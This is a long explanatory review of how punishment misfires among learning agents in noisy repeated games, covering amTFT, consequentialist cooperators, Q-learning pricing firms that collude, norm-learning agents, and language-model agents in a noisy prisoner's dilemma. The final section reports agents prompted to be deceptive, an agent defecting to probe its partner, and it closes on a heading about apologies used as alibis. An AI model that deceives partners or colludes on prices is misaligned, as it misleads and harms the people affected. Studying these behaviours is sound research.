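Under noise, mistaking an accident for a real defection can lead to repeated retaliation. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) gave agents the reference game's payoffs and the true noise rate, ε. The agents then learned an estimate, p, of how likely their partner was to intend cooperation after a round of mutual cooperation. If the partner then defects once, the defection is more likely an accident than deliberate only if p is greater than 1 − ε. With 10% noise, the agent must already have been more than 90% confident that its partner would intend to cooperate.

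Agents that look at several rounds together can tolerate more. Over h rounds, an agent forgives k defections as long as

k < ½[h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ))/ln((1 − ε)/ε)].

The formula starts from half the rounds, and its second term raises or lowers that number according to how likely the partner was to intend cooperation throughout. With a window of five rounds, the agents could forgive two defections at each of the noise levels below, though their confidence in each other varied between levels.

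| Noise | Learned chance that the partner intends to cooperate | Chance that it does so for five rounds | Actual mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 76% | 26% | 25% |

Cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15% noise. An agent whose confidence falls too low starts to defect on purpose, and its partner correctly infers hostile intent and retaliates. These deliberate defections enter both agents' records and lower their confidence further. Accidents may have started the retaliation, but by this stage both agents are reading each other correctly. Simpler agents that took every move at face value declined more gradually and did better at 15% noise.

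Against a tit-for-tat partner, whose rule never changes, there was no such collapse. Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intent consistently helped there, but the advantage looks small. In their preliminary search for good settings, the versions they chose scored within 0.03 points a round of each other at noise levels from 5% to 20%.

In the same search, cooperation depended heavily on how often the agents revised their models. With 5% noise and the five-round window, two intent-inferring agents cooperated with each other 16% of the time when they revised their models every 5 rounds, and 82% of the time when they revised them every 50 rounds.

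## How do punishments engineered into deep reinforcement learning agents misfire?

In the prisoner's dilemma, every move is either cooperation or defection. In most other settings, an agent has to work out which behaviour counts as defection, and it can get this wrong even when it sees everything correctly. For example, an agent on a grid can only move up, down, left or right, and whether a step to the left is a defection depends on what lies there and what happens next.

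From 2017 onwards, researchers built punishing agents for such settings with deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with a neural network. They trained a cooperative policy and a selfish policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They then added a switching rule, which decides when the agent should change from the cooperative policy to the selfish one. The agent punishes by acting selfishly for a while, so whether a punishment misfires depends on the switching rule.

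Ordinary training seldom produces conditional cooperation. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained pairs of selfish learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners could see the previous round, so they could have played tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. They reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice even in a single round. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a policy with no memory can sustain only mutual defection. A switching rule adds memory, usually as a running total.

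### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), first described in 2017, learns a cooperative policy and a selfish policy by playing against a copy of itself. Each copy receives the sum of both rewards when learning the cooperative policy, and only its own reward when learning the selfish one.

During play, the agent keeps track of how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. At each step it compares the partner's action, a, with the action that its own cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place, c. The difference is the debit:

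D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the partner can expect after taking action a in situation s, if both agents cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the debit by simulating many continuations of the game from each action. It adds the debits to a running total W and cooperates as long as W stays at or below a threshold T. Once W exceeds T, the agent resets W to zero and plays selfishly for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.

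In the reference game, defecting against a cooperator produces a debit of 2, and each round of mutual defection takes 2 points from the partner. With T = 1 and α = 1.5, a single defection triggers punishment. The punishment must take away more than 3 points, so it lasts two rounds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that this deters defection if the estimates are exact, there is no noise and punishment can lower the partner's payoff enough. A partner that knows when the agent is punishing then does best by cooperating at all other times. With imperfect estimates, the designer has to compromise. A higher T tolerates more error but lets the partner gain more before the agent punishes it, while a higher α deters more strongly but makes each misfire more damaging.

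Raising the threshold T only postpones some misfires, because W does not fade with time. If the estimation errors are random and average zero, W drifts up and down and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Doubling T makes this take about four times as long. If the errors are slightly biased towards detecting defection, W rises steadily, and doubling T only doubles the time.

Lerer and Peysakhovich preferred simulations to a learned estimate of Q partly because any bias in the estimate would accumulate in this way. But when Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues reused the algorithm in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), random error in long simulations made the debit so variable that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They switched to comparing only the immediate rewards of the two actions, which is steadier but misses any later harm.

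### Why grim trigger collapsed without a defector

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agent in two games. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five board and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players' combined total is highest when neither scores.

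They also tested a grim-trigger agent built from the same learned policies. It switched permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner took an action that the agent's own cooperative policy would not have chosen. The table gives each agent's average score.

| Agent | Coins, own kind | Coins, with a cooperator | Coins, with a selfish agent | Pong, own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 68 | −56 | −1 |
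| Always selfish | 2 | 109 | 2 | −7 |
| amTFT | 63 | 69 | −14 | −2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 109 | 2 | −7 |

Two grim-trigger agents started out cooperating but scored no better than two selfish agents. An unconditional cooperator scored −56 against a grim-trigger agent, the same as against a selfish agent.

Grim trigger mistook harmless differences in movement for defection. Two networks can both learn to collect only their own coins and still move differently, since a player can reach a coin by going up and then left or left and then up. If two policies differ on 1% of steps, they have less than a 1% chance of matching for 500 steps. amTFT avoids most of these misfires because it measures how much the partner gains from an action, so the debit averages zero when two routes lead to the same result.

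Punishment was still useful in Coins. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent, the learner came to cooperate, whereas it took coins of both colours when trained against an unconditional cooperator.

### How one punishment provokes another

The proof for amTFT assumes a partner that knows when the agent is punishing, but a second amTFT agent lacks this information. It observes its partner playing selfishly and adds the partner's gains to its own total, so it can mistake punishment for defection.

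Suppose two amTFT agents play the reference game with T = 1 and α = 1.5, and an estimation error pushes A's total above the threshold after round 9. Under the algorithm, an agent does not count debits while it is punishing.

| Round | A | B | Debit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | punishes | cooperates | B counts 2 |
| 11 | punishes | punishes | none |
| 12 | cooperates | punishes | A counts 2 |
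| 13 | punishes | cooperates | B counts 2 |
| 14 | punishes | punishes | none |
| 15 | cooperates | punishes | A counts 2 |

The pattern then repeats, and each agent averages 2 points a round. A misreading starts the same feud between two agents with fixed two-round punishments, but here neither agent has misread a move.

A higher threshold would make the feud less likely to start but not end it. Each agent would wait for more defections before punishing, but would then punish for longer, because k grows with the debit. The agent that starts punishing later also finishes later, and its partner counts enough defections in between to start again. If A could tell B when it was punishing, B could leave those rounds out of its total.

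Lerer and Peysakhovich did not report how punishments followed one another, but their scores in Coins fit this account. Two unconditional cooperators earned 136 points together. A cooperator and an amTFT agent earned 134, so one agent's misfires lowered the pair's total by about 2 points. If the effects of misfires simply added up, two amTFT agents would lose about 4 points, but they earned only 126, a loss of 10. Counter-punishment could explain the additional loss. The Pong scores are too small and too coarsely rounded to show whether the same thing happened there.

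### Judging a partner by results

amTFT needs to see its partner's actions and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built an agent that needs neither. Their consequentialist conditional cooperator (CCC) looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly otherwise. In the long-run version, the threshold is

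(1 − α)r₁ + αr₂,

where r₁ is the agent's average reward when both agents cooperate and r₂ is its average when it cooperates with a selfish partner. Here α is a leniency setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α in amTFT.

In games of limited length, the threshold must allow for more bad luck, so the agent simulates many games and computes a new threshold at each step. It replaces r₁ with a low percentile, q, of the total rewards from simulated games between two cooperators. If q is 10%, a tenth of those games fall below that level at any given step. A small α lowers the threshold slightly further, so a little under a tenth of games between cooperators would look like defection at that step. A lower q or a higher α reduces these false positives but misses more real defection.

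Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the CCC agent in Fishery, a game where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the agents earn the most together by leaving the young fish alone. With q at 10% and α at 0.05, the CCC agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting it.

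In the reference game, an α of 0.05 gives a long-run threshold of 2.85. With this rule, the agents recover well from a single mistake. If A defects by mistake in round 10, B's average drops to 2.7 and B defects once. Both agents then have 32 points from 11 rounds, an average of 2.91. Both cooperate again, because the points A gained from its mistake keep its average above the threshold after the punishment.

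Bad luck is more dangerous, because one agent loses points without the other gaining any. Suppose both agents cooperate in round 10, but B gets 0 points instead of 3 for some unrelated reason.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's average so far | B's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cooperate | cooperate | 3.000 | 2.700 |
| 11 | cooperate | defect | 2.727 | 2.909 |
| 12 | defect | cooperate | 2.917 | 2.667 |
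| 13 | cooperate | defect | 2.692 | 2.846 |
| 14 | defect | defect | 2.571 | 2.714 |

After round 13, both averages are below 2.85, so both agents defect. This lowers the averages further, and neither agent ever cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer's guarantee that cooperation recovers does not apply here, because it requires a partner that always cooperates. They note that a partner can speed up the agent's return to cooperation by giving it extra reward, but a second CCC agent has no rule for doing so. However, pairs of these agents did well in the Pong experiments below, so such breakdowns cannot have been common there.

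The opposite weakness appeared when harm was rare and large. In ordinary Pong, the opponent lost 2 points each time an agent scored. In a risky version, the opponent had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the average harm was the same. Games lasted 1,000 steps.

| Agent and game | Score with its own kind | Score with a selfish partner, relative to two selfish agents | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
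|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, ordinary | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| CCC, risky | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT, ordinary | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| amTFT, risky | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, a partner earned 5.7 points more by exploiting the CCC agent than by cooperating with it. A selfish partner had a 48% chance of scoring seven times without causing any harm, and until harm occurred, the agent's rewards gave it no reason to punish. Punishment is delayed further because the threshold has to be lenient enough to allow for the large losses that honest partners occasionally cause by accident.

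amTFT still deterred selfish partners, since it responds to expected gains and not to what happens to follow. But two amTFT agents did worse with each other in the risky game than in the ordinary one. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the agent needs many more simulations when losses are rare and large. Noisier estimates, and therefore more misfires, probably explain much of the drop.

Agents that judge partners by results can also punish good intentions. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person decides how to split some money by choosing which of two dice to roll. One die usually gives an equal split and the other usually doesn't. A CCC agent would punish a partner that chose the fairer die but had an unlucky roll, as people often do.

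### When agents disagree about what is fair

Better estimates would prevent many of these misfires, but not those that arise when agents have different ideas of cooperation. Stastny and colleagues studied games with several good outcomes that favour different players. In one game, both players get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the second gives them 2 each. An agent that maximises the total prefers the first option, while one that cares most about the worse-off player prefers the second. They call a conflict between such principles normative disagreement.

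In one experiment, versions of amTFT trained on different principles played each other in a variant of Coins. Two players could collect a shared coin by moving onto it together, which gave the highest total reward but favoured one of them. Other coins needed only one player to collect them. Under a principle that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player may take some of these to make the rewards more equal. An agent that aimed for the highest total reward counted some of this as defection and punished it.

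Scores ranged from 0, a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, the best result under one of the two principles. Pairs scored 0.82 when both agents maximised the total and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. With one agent of each kind, the score was 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped roles. The roles probably mattered because only the disadvantaged player has a reason to take extra coins to reduce inequality, and if that player maximises the total instead, the other has nothing to punish.

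These punishments misfire because the punished agent is following its own cooperative policy. Forgiveness would end the conflict after an accident, but here the partner goes back to the same behaviour and the debits build up again. A higher threshold delays the punishment but does not prevent it. If the disputed behaviour gains the partner half a point per step, the debits reach a threshold of 5 after 10 steps and a threshold of 50 after 100.

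Stastny and colleagues also proved that two agents can each follow a policy that is optimal under its own principle and still end up punishing each other forever. From some point on, each earns at most what it could guarantee itself against a partner trying to minimize its reward. The proof uses permanent punishment and does not assume the agents are short-sighted.

Their remedy was to give an agent a set of acceptable principles. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another principle in the set, and if so, it chooses again which principle to follow. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, giving both principles to the agent that penalised inequality raised the score to 0.69, and giving both to the agent that maximised the total raised it to 0.91. The drawback is that an agent that accepts either principle will end up following the one its partner insists on.

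### Switching rules built since

The closest recent successor to amTFT is the agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026). It never sees its partner's rewards, so it estimates them from the rewards it would expect in the partner's position. It can learn both its policies while playing. Its punishing policy is designed to lower the partner's estimated reward, so a misfire may do more harm than a period of ordinary selfish play.

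The switching rule measures how far the partner's action has reduced the agent's own expected reward, compared with what the agent would expect from a cooperative partner. It adds each shortfall, δ, to a running total:

G = max(0, previous G + δ).

When G exceeds a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps and resets the total. Because G cannot fall below zero, a partner cannot use good behaviour to build up credit against a later large defection. Statisticians call such a total a CUSUM. They often subtract a small allowance at each step so that ordinary fluctuations do not accumulate, but this version has no allowance, so random errors will eventually push the total over the threshold.

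In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns a total of 6 points, two agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ended up with a total of 2. When a PPO agent learned alongside the switching agent instead, the total rose to 5.99. Without the switching rule, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 and the PPO agent earned 3.7.

Punishment helped less in a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Each agent could "zap" the other to disable it for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the version that always followed its cooperative policy. Total reward was 16 with switching and 18 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Defection is hard to define in this game because an agent that ignores the river also reduces its own future supply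 of apples.

Morri and colleagues tested the switching rule only against PPO, not against another switching agent. Like amTFT, their agent stops evaluating its partner while punishing it, but the partner receives no signal that it is being punished. Two of these agents could therefore fall into the same kind of feud.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by separating punishment from the moves of the game. It trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would do the most harm. The punisher gives up some of its own reward to impose a fine, and it fines more harmful actions more heavily. It also punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced defection. The network evaluates only moves in the game, so a fine cannot count as a defection and provoke another fine.

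The method depends heavily on that network. In Coins, agents earned a collective reward of 24.6 with the trained network and 0.01 with a randomly initialised one. Under a rival method, which gave agents an artificial reward for punishing, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

Tang and colleagues' formula can also impose the full fine for a slight harm. It treats an action as a defection if the network gives it an above-average probability. Unless all the probabilities are equal, at least one action always qualifies, and the most harmful one gets the full fine. In the two games where Tang and colleagues tracked punishment directly, their agent mostly spared cooperators. But their main scores leave out losses from fines, so they would not reveal unnecessary punishment in other games.

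Researchers can also build milder sanctions into the environment. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test environments, includes some where sanctions grow with continued defection and shrink when cooperation returns.

Statistical tests can limit misfires more directly. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) consider agents that agree to randomise their moves in fixed proportions, so no single move can prove a defection. Each agent keeps testing whether the others' moves fit the agreement and punishes once the evidence against it is strong enough. One version keeps the chance of ever punishing a cooperator below a chosen limit, however long the game lasts, but it deters only partners that deviate in the same way throughout. A second version tests moves in batches and deters any kind of deviation, but without that overall limit. If each batch has a 1% chance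 of a false alarm, the first comes after 100 batches on average. In both versions punishment is permanent, as under grim trigger.

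## What do agents that learned to punish by trial and error do after an accident?

Agents that learn by trial and error learn most about the situations they meet most often. Once two learners cooperate reliably, defections become rare, so their response to an accidental one may depend on a few experiences from early in training. The developers did not program that response and may not see it until the first accident.

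### Habits that two learners can settle into

The simplest of these agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected future reward from each action in each situation. An agent that remembers only the last round of a prisoner's dilemma distinguishes four situations. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium* (Ueda, 2021) studies two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. They stop changing when each strategy is the best reply to the other in every situation, including those that only an accident can produce. If the players remember one round, do not randomise and use the same strategy, they can stop only at grim trigger, constant defection or win-stay lose-shift.

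Tit-for-tat is missing from the learned strategies because a learner would do better to drop it after an accident. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, the learner can overlook it and get 3 in every round after that, or retaliate and start a cycle of alternating defections in which it gets 5 and 0 in turn. Overlooking the mistake is better if the discount factor δ is above 2/3. If δ is below 2/3, retaliating is better, but defecting without provocation is then also better than cooperating.

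Win-stay, lose-shift is also ruled out under the reference payoffs, because it would need a δ above 1. Grim trigger is therefore the only remaining cooperative habit with a one-round memory. Ueda proves that grim trigger is still an equilibrium when learners can remember more rounds, and gives examples of habits that use memory of a second round. The table shows which of these habits can last in the reference game, and what two agents with the same habit do if one of them slips in round 10.

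| Habit | Required δ | After the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | above 0.50 | Both defect from round 11 on |
| Delayed grim trigger (looks only at the round before last) | above 0.71 | Both defect in every second round, starting in round 12 |
| All-or-None (cooperates if the agents' moves matched in each of the last two rounds) | above 0.62 | Both defect in rounds 11 and 12, then cooperate |

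Only All-or-None recovers from an accident, and it does so in the same way as Prudent Pavlov. Delayed grim trigger leaves the pair averaging 2 points a round. The analysis doesn't include noise during play. It identifies where learning can stop but doesn't show how often learners get there.

### Learning to forgive, and learning to shape a partner

Other learners adjust their strategies in small steps. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 such agents. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another, called its forgiveness, after its partner defected. Every agent played all the others, then changed both probabilities in the direction that raised its own average payoff fastest.

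In their game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. One extra act of cooperation loses the agent c and brings back br on average, so learners become more cooperative only if r is above c/b. In a random starting population, r averages zero, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff, and forgiveness fell to its minimum in every simulation.

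If the agents all learned at the same rate, they then ended up always defecting. If the rates varied, slow learners still reciprocated cooperation after forgiveness had vanished, which made cooperation profitable again. The population then moved to tit-for-tat and on to generous tit-for-tat. With c at half of b, the agents ended up forgiving about half of all defections, so m was about 0.5 and an accident would lead to two defections on average. Molander's formula also gives 0.5 as the largest safe rate of forgiveness for these payoffs. Above that rate, r would fall below c/b and cooperation would no longer be profitable.

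Wolfe and Plotkin kept every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, which amounts to a 0.1% slip rate in both learning and play. They did not vary this rate or track individual accidents. Their results suggest that the stopping point of training matters, since agents whose training ended at the tit-for-tat stage would have an m close to 1.

These learners treat their partners' strategies as fixed. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, accounts for how the partner will learn. A LOLA agent has a reason to punish, because keeping its own r high makes cooperation the more rewarding choice for its partner, so the partner learns to cooperate.

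In Foerster and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, which had no accidental flips, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat. After an accidental defection, two exact tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating in turn. But LOLA agents learn probabilities, and even a 10% chance of cooperating after a defection would limit feuds to ten defections on average. LOLA did less well when Tang and colleagues ran it in Coins, a larger problem, also without noise. The agents only partly learned to leave each other's coins alone.

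### A forced price cut

The best-known evidence of learned punishment comes from simulated markets. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning firms that repeatedly set prices, and the firms settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. They concluded that the firms had learned to punish.

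Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Each firm chose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices. On average, the trained pairs settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.93. The researchers then switched learning off and forced one firm to undercut the other. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30. In 98% of pairs, the firms returned to their earlier pricing, after 4.7 periods on average. The firm that undercut gained 0.035 in profit immediately but lost 0.208 later, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

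*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes an even shorter response, again to one forced deviation. The punishment lasts one period. The firms then match each other's price and raise it together in small steps until it returns to its level before the deviation.

Either response would be close to ideal after an accident, since it deters deliberate price cuts and then ends. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced firms to raise their price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price from 1.78 to about 1.51 before both firms' prices returned to normal. If the response is a punishment, firms punish a rival for helping them as readily as for undercutting them.

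The recovery can be explained without any rule for punishing. Once learning stops, the two firms' last prices determine their next ones, and there are only 225 possible combinations. In 914 pairs, all 225 eventually lead to the same prices, so the firms recover from any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took about 14 periods rather than the 5 that trained pairs took. In the 18 trained pairs that did not recover from the forced cut, the firms settled into a different pattern, which would last until something else disturbed it.

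The recovery also depended on the partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched firms from separate training runs, prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, leaving little cooperation for an accident to disturb. They also paired the trained firms with a scripted grim-trigger rival that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the firms had undercut it, which permanently ended cooperation.

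The learned response also did not deter a more patient cheat. A firm could have earned 17.5% more on average by planning a whole series of prices around its partner's reactions. The trained firms kept prices high because they had stopped experimenting and never found such a plan. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise gives conditions under which Q-learning firms keep prices high without punishing at all, and others under which they play grim trigger. High prices are therefore weak evidence of how a pair will react to an accident.

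In these experiments, the only noise in training was the firms' own exploration, and the only disturbance in testing was a single forced move. In a 2021 study, Calvano and colleagues added noise to the market itself, using a version of Green and Porter's model. The firms learned to fight price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. They fought them after weak demand as well as after real cheating, but as in the original model, these misfires did not spiral.

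### Training with noise

If agents rarely have accidents in training, a designer can add some. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* allows a direct comparison between strategies trained without noise and strategies trained with 5% of moves flipped. Training repeatedly varied the strategies and kept those that scored best against a large collection of opponents. All the trained strategies then entered two tournaments of 176 strategies, one without noise and one with 5% noise. Both tournaments used the reference payoffs and 200-round games.

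| Strategy | Noise in training | Score without noise (rank) | Score at 5% noise (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | none | 2.955 (1st) | outside the top 15 |
| 16-state machine | none | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| 16-state machine | 5% | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Small neural network | none | 2.912 (7th) | 2.410 (4th) |
| Small neural network | 5% | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
| DBS (designed by hand) | not trained | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) |

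Training with noise lowered the score of the state machine, which switches between internal states as the game goes on, by 0.03 in noise-free games and raised it by 0.14 in noisy ones. The neural network lost 0.05 and gained 0.12. But noisy training alone was not enough. One noise-trained strategy, which chose its moves with probabilities based on the last two rounds and the opponent's opening moves, came only 11th at 5% noise, behind some rules that people had written. In such a short record, the same few moves can be a probe, an apology or a retaliation. The neural network also received running totals of each side's past behaviour.

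The tournament did not count retaliations, but the number of matches won is indirect evidence of them. Under noise, the network trained without noise outscored its opponent in 138 of 175 matches, up from 43 in the noise-free tournament. The network trained with noise won only 75 but earned more. Spiteful tit-for-tat, which defects forever after two defections in a row, won 155. An agent that gives up on cooperation is hard to outscore but earns little, so the network trained without noise had probably learned some form of prolonged retaliation.

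The strategies with the shortest memory show how this can happen. When the researchers trained a table that remembered only the last round, it learned grim trigger. A version that could randomise came tenth without noise. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting its partner, 52% of the time after being exploited and 12% of the time after mutual defection. If one of two such agents slips, it keeps defecting as long as its partner cooperates. Once the partner defects too, they restore cooperation only when both happen to cooperate in the same round. At these probabilities, recovery takes about 100 rounds on average, half the length of a match.

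Mahadew and Shock's agents learned while they played, so they faced noise throughout, and their cooperation collapsed as noise rose. Their estimates show how one retaliation makes the next more likely. At 5% noise, after a round in which both players had meant to cooperate, an agent estimated a 95% chance that its partner meant to cooperate. After a round in which the agent had meant to defect and its partner had meant to cooperate, the estimate was 45%. An agent that judges each round separately would therefore forgive a defection only in the first case, and would treat any defection that follows its own retaliation as hostile.

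Cooperation also disappeared against win-stay, lose-shift at every noise level above zero, but the learners' scores stayed high. They had learned to defect constantly, which against this partner averages 3 points a round, as much as mutual cooperation. A fall in cooperation under noise therefore does not by itself show a retaliation spiral. Mahadew and Shock report cooperation and payoffs but not how many punishments followed each accident, so their results do not give a value for m. When they switched to the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, a game with no temptation to exploit a cooperator, cooperation between learners declined gradually instead of collapsing.

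### Learning whom to punish

In all these games, the researchers had already decided which move was the defection. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that have to learn which moves count as defection from each other's punishments. In one of their games, agents plant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. An agent can "zap" a nearby agent, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

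Every agent sees who zapped whom, and in what circumstances. It uses this record to train a classifier network that predicts whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation. The agent receives a bonus for each zap that matches the prediction and a penalty twice as large for each zap that does not.

When an agent's classifier makes an error, the agent thus punishes wrongly and earns a bonus for it. The sanction also goes into the public record, where it can cause errors in every other classifier, so misfires can spread even if no victim retaliates. The record also includes zaps that agents fired at rivals just to reach berries first, which the classifiers count as disapproval. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

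The method still raised collective reward, but only if the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps. When training continued, reward rose early and then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents exploring at random may have kept punishing cooperators until the classifiers learned to classify cooperators as deserving punishment, or that the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognize defection once agents had stopped defecting. The experiments added no noise beyond exploration and did not measure retaliation. The penalty would discourage retaliation whenever the group approved of the punisher.

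Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, made wrong punishments expensive. Groups of five agents played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs and could punish after each round. Punishing a cooperator cost the punisher 10 points, while punishing a defector earned it a net 2. (When punishing a defector cost a net 3 points instead, the agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed.)

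Agents that could punish only their own partners began by punishing cooperators widely, and defection stayed high for about 350 of the 2,000 training episodes. They then learned to punish almost only defectors. When outsiders punished instead, cooperation spread sooner, but the outsiders never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defections became rare before all the agents had learned to tell defectors from cooperators. Exploration cannot fully explain the continued punishment of cooperators, because agents in both arrangements kept making at least 20% of their punishment decisions at random.

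These misfires could not start a retaliation spiral either. The network that decided on punishment received only the moves in the dilemma as input, so an agent could not punish another for punishing it. The misfires did their damage through learning, because cooperators that lost points had less incentive to keep cooperating. Exploration was again the only source of noise.

Tang and colleagues' agent fines a defection with a probability equal to the share of past periods in which punishment seemed effective. Unless defections were already rarer than a set tolerance, a period counts as a failure if they were at least as frequent as in the previous period or stayed close to their average.

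Punishment cannot make true accidents rarer. If accidents are frequent, the agent records repeated failures and almost stops fining them. If they are rarer than the tolerance, the agent counts every period as a success and keeps fining each accident it detects. Tang and colleagues added no noise to their games, but they tested the agent against a partner that moved at random. The agent punished that partner often at first, then less as the fines proved useless.

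## How do language models react to accidental defections in repeated games?

A language-model agent usually hasn't practised a repeated game before playing it, so its habits come from its general training and the wording of its instructions. Researchers have run many prisoner's dilemmas with such agents, but few have flipped moves to simulate mistakes. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment with flipped moves, and they also let some of the agents exchange messages.

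### A silent feud

The experiment used Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. Two agents played for 30 rounds with the reference payoffs, and each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The agents were told that either player might occasionally take an unintended action, but not how often. They were also told that there was a 70% chance of another round after each one, so they did not know when the game would end.

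Neutral agents pursued only their own payoff. Benevolent agents were told to value their partner's payoff as much as their own, but to defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents were self-interested and free to mislead. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

In one silent game, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". The other retaliated, and they fell out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that its partner was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected in every remaining round.

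This feud began with a deliberate defection, so the first punishment was not a misfire. But the partner could not distinguish a deliberate test from an accidental defection, and would probably have reacted to an accident in the same way.

An agent also has little way of knowing that noise flipped its own move. Before each round, it receives a list of the moves as they were carried out, each introduced with "You chose". If noise turned its cooperation into defection, it reads that it chose to defect and has no record of intending to cooperate. Contrite tit-for-tat, too, fails when it has no record of the move it intended.

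### What messages change

When neutral agents could exchange messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after a mutual defection rose from 9% (95% CI 5% to 14%) to 22% (95% CI 18% to 27%). In this one respect, they went from about as forgiving as a generous tit-for-tat strategy that overlooks a tenth of defections to about as forgiving as one that overlooks almost a quarter.

If both agents decided independently, they would return to cooperation in the same round after about 3% of mutual defections without messages and 8% with them, counting flipped moves. Messages can improve on the independent rate by getting both agents to return at once. In one game, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and in round 18 they did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret the message as blaming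 noise for the recent trouble. It reads more like a proposal to start again, which has the advantage that neither agent needs to know who defected by accident.

The benefit was still modest. Two neutral agents earned 2.33 points a round, according to a payoff table that evidently covers the games with messages. Without messages, two tit-for-tat agents would average 2.37 points a round over 30 rounds with the same noise. Two generous tit-for-tat agents that forgive a third of defections would average 2.75, and two unconditional cooperators would average 2.89.

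Two benevolent agents earned only 1.90. Even with messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate in just 33% of rounds. Their play most resembled "hard tit-for-tat", which defects if its partner has defected in any of the last three rounds, so one isolated defection provokes three (m = 3). The instruction to defend their score may be responsible, because a well-meaning partner often appears to be exploiting them when one move in ten flips.

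### When an apology is an alibi

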